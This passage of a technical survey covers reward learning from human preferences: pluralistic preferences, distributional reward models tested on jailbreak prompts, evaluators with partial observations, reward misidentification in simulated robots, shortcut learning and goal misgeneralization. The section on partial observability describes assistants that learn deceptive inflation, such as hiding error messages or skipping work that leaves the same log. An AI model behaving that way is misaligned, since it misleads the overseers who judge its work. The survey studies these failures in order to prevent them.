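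Both rules still choose A in the 80/20 example, because they too count votes. But Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee of any method that uses one comparison per person. They assume that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with reliability β. They measure loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value of the chosen policy, in the worst population that fits the comparisons. For large β, this ratio can reach about β or more when developers optimise a Bradley-Terry reward without a drift penalty, while Nash learning keeps it to about β/2.

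Asking each person more than one question can also help. With one answer each, a population of indifferent people looks the same as one split evenly between two strong and opposite preferences. If we ask everyone the same question twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves about half the time, while people with strong preferences will rarely do so. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. Developers could then maximise average value or choose a more egalitarian goal. They would have to record which answers came from the same person, which would be easy for many datasets.

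### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a reward model that can detect hidden context nobody recorded. Instead of a single score, distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each response a distribution of scores, meant to show how its value varies with the hidden context. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the predicted probability that people prefer a to b is

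Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Another version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement in the judgments and not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as the dataset grows.

The researchers tested DPL on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared chatbot answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. If a developer pools the two kinds of comparison, the criterion becomes hidden context. In the original data, however, the prompts largely revealed the criterion, because most harmlessness comparisons used prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187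 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into causing harm.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with human judgments of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
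| DPL with mean and spread, ranked cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL with ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL with ten scores, ranked cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking uses the 1st percentile of each response's distribution instead of its mean. Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts are often helpful in a narrow sense, so they score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. This spread lowers their 1st percentile. When responses were ranked by mean, the DPL models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking.

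DPL also detected the mixture of criteria. In the version that predicts a mean and spread, visible features explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data. These results support the claim that hidden context contributes to jailbreaks, but the relabelling made the conflict between criteria sharper than in the original dataset. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

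Penalising responses that people disagree about is itself an inductive bias, and it suits some kinds of hidden context better than others. In the 80/20 example, the true mean and standard deviation are 0.8 and 0.4 for A, and 2 and 4 for B. A bell curve with these values has a 1st percentile of about −0.1 for A and −7.3 for B. Ranking by this percentile therefore puts A first, even though ranking by the mean correctly puts B first. The large spread is evidence that people disagree about B, but it doesn't show whether B is dangerous or meets a minority's need. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with a large spread, which seems sensible because a person can often tell which of these is the case.

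Preferences also don't uniquely determine the means and spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Neither change affects a ranking by percentile, but the size of a spread has no meaning on its own. To set the scale, they label each response as above or below two fixed quality thresholds. For example, if a response's value exceeds 0 with probability 84% and exceeds 1 with probability 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. On four datasets with split votes, the method improved both reward models and the language models trained on them. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models or from language models used as judges, so the scale reflects those judges'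 standards and not necessarily the annotators'.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can also have less information than the policy being trained. Someone who rates a coding assistant may read only a log of its work, and ChatGPT users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened and compares the returns they expect under that belief. Let B(s′ | o) be the probability the evaluator gives to the sequence of events s′ after observing o. If a learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, and the same events always produce the same observations, it learns, up to a constant,

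G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′),

where G is the true return, o(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens, and the sum runs over all possible sequences s′. The learned return therefore measures how good the events look. If two sequences leave the same log, they get the same score, however different they are.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5, failure −1 and skipping the installation 0. By default, the log shows only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no installation. A verbose option also reports success, but the user dislikes the long output, which reduces the value of success. Suppose the reduced value is 4 and half of all attempts succeed. The table compares two evaluators who see a log that shows neither success nor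 an error. The trusting one thinks the installation succeeded with probability 90%, and the sceptical one with probability 10%.

| Assistant's action | True average return | How it looks to the trusting evaluator | How it looks to the sceptical evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with the default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

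The best action is to install with the default log, but the assistant doesn't learn this from either evaluator's feedback. It learns to skip the installation if the evaluator is trusting, and to use the verbose log if the evaluator is sceptical. This switches at a probability of 30%. No level of trust makes the default installation look best, because skipping produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

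Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true return. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Each is zero when there is no error in that direction. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better overall. Skipping NumPy fits this definition with the trusting evaluator, since it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 4.5. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true return is lower too. With the sceptical evaluator, the verbose log fits this definition because it reduces the underestimation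 error from 2.25 to 0 but lowers the true return by 0.5.

These two failures cover every case in which the learned objective leads to a worse policy, as long as the events determine the observations. For any policy,

apparent return = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation.

A policy that looks better than the truly best one but has a lower true return must have more overestimation or less underestimation. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that such a policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Skipping NumPy under the trusting evaluator technically shows both, because it also removes the default installation's small underestimation error of 0.25.

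The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects. Someone who knew that the assistant always skips NumPy would value a silent log at 0. But training keeps changing the policy, so an evaluator who was right to trust an early version of the assistant may be wrong to trust a later one. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned deceptive behaviour from evaluators with partial observations or limited time, so the concern has support beyond small constructed examples.

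Evaluators can also misjudge the consequences of an interaction even when they see all of it. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who mispredict how an assistant's advice will affect them, much like the judges with false expectations in Marklund and Van Roy's work. For example, a shopper may rate a confident recommendation highly and regret the purchase a week later. The paper distinguishes this problem from the failures that Lang and colleagues describe, in which all the value arises within the interaction. It proposes collecting feedback after evaluators have seen simulated consequences of the interaction.

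### What remains ambiguous when the beliefs are known

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes undo the distortion. In the NumPy example, the trusting evaluator values a silent log at 4.5, which is 0.9 times the value of success plus 0.1 times the value of skipping. The learner can work out the value of skipping from unambiguous logs. It first compares an immediate, visible failure with doing nothing and finds that a failure lowers the return by 1. It then adds 1 to the return for installing Python and visibly failing on NumPy, which gives the return for installing Python and stopping. Skipping NumPy is therefore worth 0, so success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5. When Lang and colleagues simulated evaluators with these levels of trust, a learner that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs chose the default installation in both cases.

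Another example from Lang and colleagues shows that the correction can fail even when the learner has a perfect model of the evaluator. An assistant installs CUDA, a software toolkit for graphics processors, and can use a command that hides any error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used this command, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's comparisons. Suppose both are worth 5 and the evaluator thinks them equally likely. Rewards of 15 for success with the command and −5 for success without it have the same average, so they predict the same comparisons. An assistant trained on those rewards would learn to hide errors.

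In general, the data cannot rule out a change to the returns if some reward function on states produces it and it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. Unlike potential shaping, these changes can alter the best policy in the original environment. Lang and colleagues conclude that no learning algorithm can pick out the true return without "further assumptions or inductive biases". They also give a case in which some of the returns compatible with the data lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would.

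One natural bias is to give equal rewards to outcomes that look the same, which would produce the correct 5 and 5 in the CUDA example. But the same bias would mislead the learner about a user who objects to suppressed error messages even when the installation succeeds. The learner could tell these two cases apart if the evaluator saw the actual commands for some of the installations. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few fully observed evaluations, which take more effort, with many that take less. They also suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what it did, but this requires a way to get honest answers.

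Even where the ambiguity disappears, a learner will know the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but the size of the effect depends on the situation. If the learner assumes the trusting evaluator's probability is 80% instead of 90%, it infers that success is worth 5.6 instead of 5. If it assumes the sceptical evaluator's probability is 5% instead of 10%, it infers a value of 10. The second error is half as large but distorts the inferred value far more, because the sceptical evaluator's judgment of a silent log contains so little information about success.

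Specifying an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic for a complex task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead describes those beliefs in terms of features that matter to the evaluator, such as whether the software works. The ambiguity disappears if different observations prompt beliefs varied enough that, together, they cover every combination of features that can occur. The paper acknowledges that in practice nobody can model these beliefs precisely or even list all the features a person uses.

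The learner may also have to guess what happened. A tutoring system, for example, records a student's answers but not what the student understands. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates such hidden states with an imperfect model and then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to the estimates. Errors in the estimates can build up from step to step, but they stay bounded if the hidden state depends weakly enough on its own past. Part of the resulting error in the reward shrinks as people supply more comparisons, and the rest shrinks only with a better model of the hidden states.

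## Robot tasks in which the reward model picked the wrong feature

A reward model can learn the wrong objective even when its inputs contain all the relevant information and every preference in its training data is correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem, and it used simulated robots. Tien and colleagues call the problem reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts new preferences well but a policy that optimises it scores poorly on the true reward.

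### Accurate predictions and poor behaviour

The main experiments used three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a particular spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so the researchers could generate preferences automatically and check the results. They took a policy trained on the true reward, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories of varying quality. They then paired each trajectory with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and always marked the one with the higher true return as preferred.

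The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a small neural network to these comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Task | Correct predictions for new pairs | Success rate of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward |
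|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The accuracy test missed the problem because the new pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs, so any misleading correlation was present in both.

A failure of policy training could also explain the low success rates. To test this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the first scored 45.0 and the second only 3.4, although the second was much better at the task. The scores were 277 and 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching. Policy training had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward in these tasks, but that reward was wrong. In an additional task, in which a simulated robot learns to run, the policy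 trained on the learned reward scored 191 and the better policy scored 816, so the fault lay mainly in policy training.

The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But faster arms had slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the model also gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at the speeds in the training data, but the policy spun the arm far faster, until the weight produced a high score.

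### The spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the spoon should be as close to the mouth as possible, whatever direction it comes from. The reward model received the spoon's position relative to the mouth, including the signed distance along the front-to-back axis. Suppose this distance is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. With illustrative numbers, a correct distance reward and the one the model learned compare as follows:

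| Position of the spoon | Signed distance | Reward for being close to the mouth | Reward for a low signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | −20 | +20 |

Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where a reward based on signed distance to the mouth is identical to one based on absolute distance. The model learned the signed version, which scores a spoon behind the person's head higher than one at the mouth. Tien and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how the model's score responded to small changes in each input. The model rewarded movement in the same direction throughout, whereas a correct reward would reverse once the spoon had passed the mouth.

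The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. It still fed them in 60% of trials, but its average true return was −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

### What made the errors worse

Tien and colleagues varied several parts of the set-up, including the number of distractors, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, the distractors included the angles and speeds of the joints, and performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed distractors. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's relative position, which does affect the true reward.

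Using a larger network did not reliably fix the problem either. Performance rose steadily with size only in Feeding with the full dataset, and larger networks did worse on small datasets. In one comparison, the larger network's learned reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the training trajectories (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23, where 0 means equivalent), but it generalised worse and was further away in the situations that the policies reached (0.71 against 0.60).

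The researchers also simulated people who made random errors, gave more weight to the end of a clip, skipped pairs of poor trajectories or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another that was trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

The simulated random errors caused harm even though they followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and affected fewer than 3% of the labels. With a finite dataset and many correlated inputs, a network can use a spurious feature to account for some of the errors. Earlier results showed that a learner can infer from such errors how much better one option is than another, but those results assume unlimited data and a learner that finds the best-fitting reward.

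Missing information caused the clearest failure. In one Feeding set-up, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with the learned reward. When the researchers hid information about the food from the reward model, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

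### Why a network prefers one feature to another

When two features both predict the preferences, a network may rely on the less predictive one because it is easier to extract from the inputs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this ease of extraction a feature's availability, and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels. The signed distance is highly available because it is one of the inputs and a network only has to multiply it by a weight, whereas computing the absolute distance takes an extra step.

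This tendency is known as simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain it by treating learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a rule and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N examples, its length is

total cost = L + N × c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and c is the average number of bits per example needed for corrections. A label costs −log₂ p bits if the rule gave it probability p, so confident correct predictions are cheap.

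Suppose a shortcut costs 10 bits plus 0.2 per example, and the true feature costs 200 bits plus 0.01 per example:

| Training examples | Cost of the shortcut | Cost of the true feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 210 | 210 |
| 10,000 | 2,010 | 300 |

The true feature takes 190 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.19 bits per example, so the learner switches to it at 190 / 0.19 = 1,000 examples. If examples that separate the two features are rarer and the saving is only 0.019 bits per example, the learner switches at 10,000 examples. If no training example separates them, both features make the same predictions on the training data and the saving is zero, so the learner keeps the shortcut however large the dataset grows.

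The robot results fit this account reasonably well. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons in Feeding from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60%. We would expect this if only a few trajectories separated the signed distance from the absolute distance.

In Itch Scratching, success never rose above about 1%. A successful scratch requires the robot to touch the right spot, move far enough from the previous point of contact and avoid pressing too hard. The reward model had all the inputs needed to detect a successful scratch but did not learn to combine them. When the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch, performance improved greatly. In the example, such an input reduces the fixed number of bits needed to describe the true feature. If that number fell from 200 to 29, the learner would switch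 to the true feature at 100 examples instead of 1,000.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as small or large, and the digit's colour provided an easy but unreliable clue. L is in principle the Kolmogorov complexity of the rule, which is uncomputable, so they estimated it from how quickly a network learned each feature when trained on that feature alone. They then predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch features. Across their experiments, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks shifted gradually instead of all at once. The theory is less useful for predicting which features will be simple in a new task, since someone first has to isolate each feature and train a network on it.

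More data can also make a network stop using the true feature. In another version of the experiment, the images contained watermarks that predicted the label very well but came in many patterns, which the network had to memorise. Networks relied on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermarks at larger ones. In the numerical example, a third feature that took 2,200 bits to specify and left no errors to correct would replace the true feature at 200,000 examples. A reward model with enough data might similarly learn the habits of particular annotators, if its inputs indirectly reveal who made each judgment.

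### Feature strength and correlation

The compression account concerns the rule that a network ends up with. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse which feature it learns first. Let α be the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature, which determine how fast the network can learn from each. At the start of training, the network learns the shortcut faster if and only if

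βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ.

The shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction α of examples, and these strengthen the network's reliance on it. The remaining 1 − α weaken that reliance, which gives the net factor α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. The true feature always agrees with the label in this model, so its strength has no such factor.

If the shortcut is three times as strong as the true feature, the network learns the shortcut first whenever α is above 2/3. At α = 0.95, for example, the left side is 2.7 times the right. At α = 0.6, it is only 0.6 times the right, so the network learns the true feature first. When the shortcut agrees with every label, α is 1 and the network learns the stronger feature first, regardless of which one people care about.

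The proof applies only to early training and assumes an extremely wide network with separate parameters for the two features. But an early lead can last. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate the final weights of a linear network trained on clusters of examples. In the simplest case, with clusters in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

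π / (v + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 1, a cluster containing 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one containing 10% gets 0.09. If a shortcut defines the larger cluster, it therefore still dominates after training. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the imbalance matters much less when the examples within each cluster are nearly identical.

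Such results cannot be due only to networks' tendency to separate the classes by the widest possible margin, which is how some researchers had explained them. Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts can still dominate when training penalises large margins.

Architecture also affects which features a network learns. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and simpler, fully connected networks on artificial features of known complexity and reliability. The transformers coped better with noisy features than the fully connected networks did, but had more trouble learning complex ones. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

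These studies involve ordinary classifiers. Their results probably carry over to reward models, since Bradley-Terry training amounts to classifying which item in each pair is better, but none of the studies tests this directly.

### Size or colour

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested reward models trained on data that could not separate size from colour. A simulated robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour in the training data, so "choose the larger cube" and "choose the red cube" could fit that data equally well. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the trajectory with the larger cube.

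| Task | Numerical inputs, one task | Images, one task | Images, all four tasks | Images, all four tasks, with stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 54.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 98.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 83.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 86.7% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

With numerical inputs, which listed each cube's size and colour, most models relied largely on size even though colour fitted the data just as well. With images, the model for the pull task chose the wrong cube about 95% of the time. Colour is probably easier than size to extract from an image, but the two versions also used different numbers and lengths of clips, so the form of the input may not be the only reason for the difference.

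Training one model on all four image tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, so a rule based on size, unlike one based on colour, could stay the same across tasks. More comparisons of the same kind helped only a little. In a numerical experiment with two tasks, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on the pick task from 57% to 69%.

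The last column of the table shows the effect of giving a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". The method turns the reason into a vector and splits the model's representation of each trajectory into a component along that vector and a remainder. Training requires the component to account for the preference and the remainder to give both trajectories the same score. In the numerical version with two tasks, accuracy on the pick task was 82% when every comparison came with a reason and 78% when only a quarter did.

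The reasons in these experiments were synthetic and always named the right feature, but real people may give incomplete or mistaken ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the intent behind demonstrations by contrasting preferred and non-preferred behaviour. People then don't have to explain themselves, but the result depends on the language model's assumptions about what they meant.

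### Better coverage and better questions

A more direct remedy is to collect comparisons that separate the features. For example, ranking a trajectory that leaves the spoon behind the person's head below one that feeds the person contradicts the signed-distance rule. Tien and colleagues drew their 52,326 comparisons from only 324 trajectories, so the dataset covered far fewer situations than the number of comparisons suggests.

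Developers don't usually know in advance which situations are missing from the training data, but the policy may find them by exploiting the reward model's errors. Tien and colleagues therefore tried collecting comparisons during policy training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original trajectories, and updated the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary and do not identify the cause. Perhaps each update left other errors for the policy to exploit.

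They also subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar situations to keep the policy close to the training data. A second network, trained in advance, estimated how unfamiliar each situation was. Performance got even worse, apparently because the policy exploited errors in the penalty as well. The drift penalty in RLHF for language models does not have this particular weakness, since it compares probabilities taken directly from the model being trained and the reference model.

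Active learning chooses the comparisons that should be most informative. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested it on six small grid tasks with built-in spurious features. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so still water usually means the agent has arrived. A reward model that learns to reward still water will give high reward wherever the agent stops.

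Two standard active learning methods did little better than choosing comparisons at random. One likely reason is that these methods select pairs the model is uncertain about, and a model can be confident about a spurious feature. They were also limited to a fixed pool of trajectories, which might contain few useful pairs.

Chen and colleagues did better by combining active selection with a full ranking. Their method inserts each selected trajectory into an ordered list, so a few answers imply many more preferences. A complete ranking of 30 trajectories implies 435 pairwise preferences. The method failed in 2 of 25 runs, compared with 6 of 25 for random comparisons, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In a separate test, random selection needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as the ranking method was with 300 questions. More data of the same kind worked here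 because the pool contained some separating examples. The ranking method may be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can imply many wrong preferences.

If the pool contains no useful pairs, the learner has to create them. This is hard at first because a robot without a reward rarely makes enough progress to produce trajectories worth comparing. *SPEAR* (2026) uses a temporary reward from a vision-language model to encourage rough progress until the learned reward can replace it.

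*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) designs new environments as well as new trajectories. It samples several rewards that are plausible given the answers so far and finds the best trajectory for each. It then searches for an environment in which comparing two of these trajectories would be most informative. In Feeding, one candidate might reward a low signed distance and another a low absolute distance. The best trajectory for the first would end behind the head and the best for the second would end at the mouth, so a person could easily choose between them.

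In a study with 25 participants, CRED learned rewards from six questions per task. The median correlation with the intended reward was 0.97 in a tabletop task and 0.78 in a navigation task. With random trajectories in random environments, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference in the tabletop task was not statistically significant. The researchers told participants which behaviour to prefer, so the study did not test how well CRED handles uncertain preferences.

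CRED also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers have listed. If people care about the absolute distance but the list contains only the signed distance, no set of questions will lead to the correct reward.

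## A maze agent that learned a place instead of a goal

In most of the robot experiments, the policies successfully pursued learned rewards that were wrong. A policy can also fail when the reward is correct, because it learns only from the situations that occur in training, where several objectives may lead to the same behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different objective from the one that training rewarded.

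### The coin and the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, so going right always led to it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

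In another game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse ran to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. We can test what a learned reward means by changing one feature and holding the others fixed, and the same test works for policies. Here, moving the cheese showed that the corner mostly determined where the mouse went.

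*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added examples, including one that nobody had designed to fail. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, although it lost points for wrong spheres and could observe the losses. It scored far worse than a random policy. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck usually does little harm, so a competent agent with the wrong objective can do more harm than an incompetent one.

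The same paper describes a case without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?"

### A correct reward and a wrong policy

When the reward function itself is wrong, the policy can behave badly and still score well on it, as the Feeding robot did. The score therefore does not reveal the problem. The maze reward, by contrast, gives nothing to a mouse sitting in an empty corner. A developer who moves the cheese will see the score drop sharply and can train the agent further with the same reward.

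Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, since in both cases the training data fit several objectives and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. They expect the network to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy uses features that are easier to learn or provides more frequent feedback.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen in one system. Developers may train a policy on an imperfect objective, and the policy may then generalise wrongly from that objective.

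### When the proxy costs too little

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse how rare such levels can be before training stops correcting the agent.

A level is one configuration of the environment, such as an arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese. It is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return. In this version of the maze, the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. Levels with the cheese in that corner are non-distinguishing, but most others are distinguishing because a mouse can run to the corner and stay there without ever reaching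 the cheese.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise expected return over the training levels, but real training is imperfect, so suppose it may stop at any policy within ε of the best expected return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy in every level and falls more than βC short of the best return in deployment.

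The proof constructs such a policy. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so

training loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε.

The policy loses at most 0.01 in training if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, but it can lose everything in deployment if every level there is distinguishing.

A loss of 0.01 is easy to overlook. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the experiments, cheese 20 steps away is worth 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. Missing the cheese in 1% of such levels lowers the average return by 0.0098, about as much as wasting ten steps in every level. A training run that stops while the mouse still takes slightly roundabout routes could therefore leave it ignoring the cheese in that 1% of levels.

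The alternative is to minimise the maximum expected regret. An imaginary adversary looks at each policy and chooses the mix of levels Λ on which its regret G is highest. Training then looks for the policy π with the lowest regret under this treatment:

minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return in deployment. The adversary could have chosen the deployment levels, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its maximum regret. A policy that observes the whole level can in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum is zero. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of about 0.01 on the original training mix, but nearly 1 when the adversary picks only distinguishing levels, so a tolerance of 0.01 now excludes it. The guarantee is weaker when the policy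 cannot observe everything relevant about the level, because there may then be no single policy that is optimal in every level.

An adversary that selects mazes for low returns does not work, because it can choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Every policy scores zero there, so the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, about 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable in most training mixes, and the agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, so a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing one.

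### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games on 13-by-13 grids. One was the cheese maze. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and the proxy was to collect keys for their own sake. Non-distinguishing levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collected every key wasted time.

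The standard method drew levels at random from a fixed mix. Two regret-based methods stored the levels with the highest regret and trained on those. The simpler one, PLR⊥, could only reuse levels it had already drawn, while ACCEL also made small edits to them. The researchers ran both with exact regret, which they calculated by solving every maze, and with estimated regret, which was the agent's best return so far in a level minus its current average.

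Standard training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the intended behaviour in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner game with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Training for longer was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, standard training gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps, which fits the theorem if longer training reduces ε. With a smaller share of such levels, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Regret-based runs took about twice as long per step, but the longer standard runs used 7.5 times as many steps.

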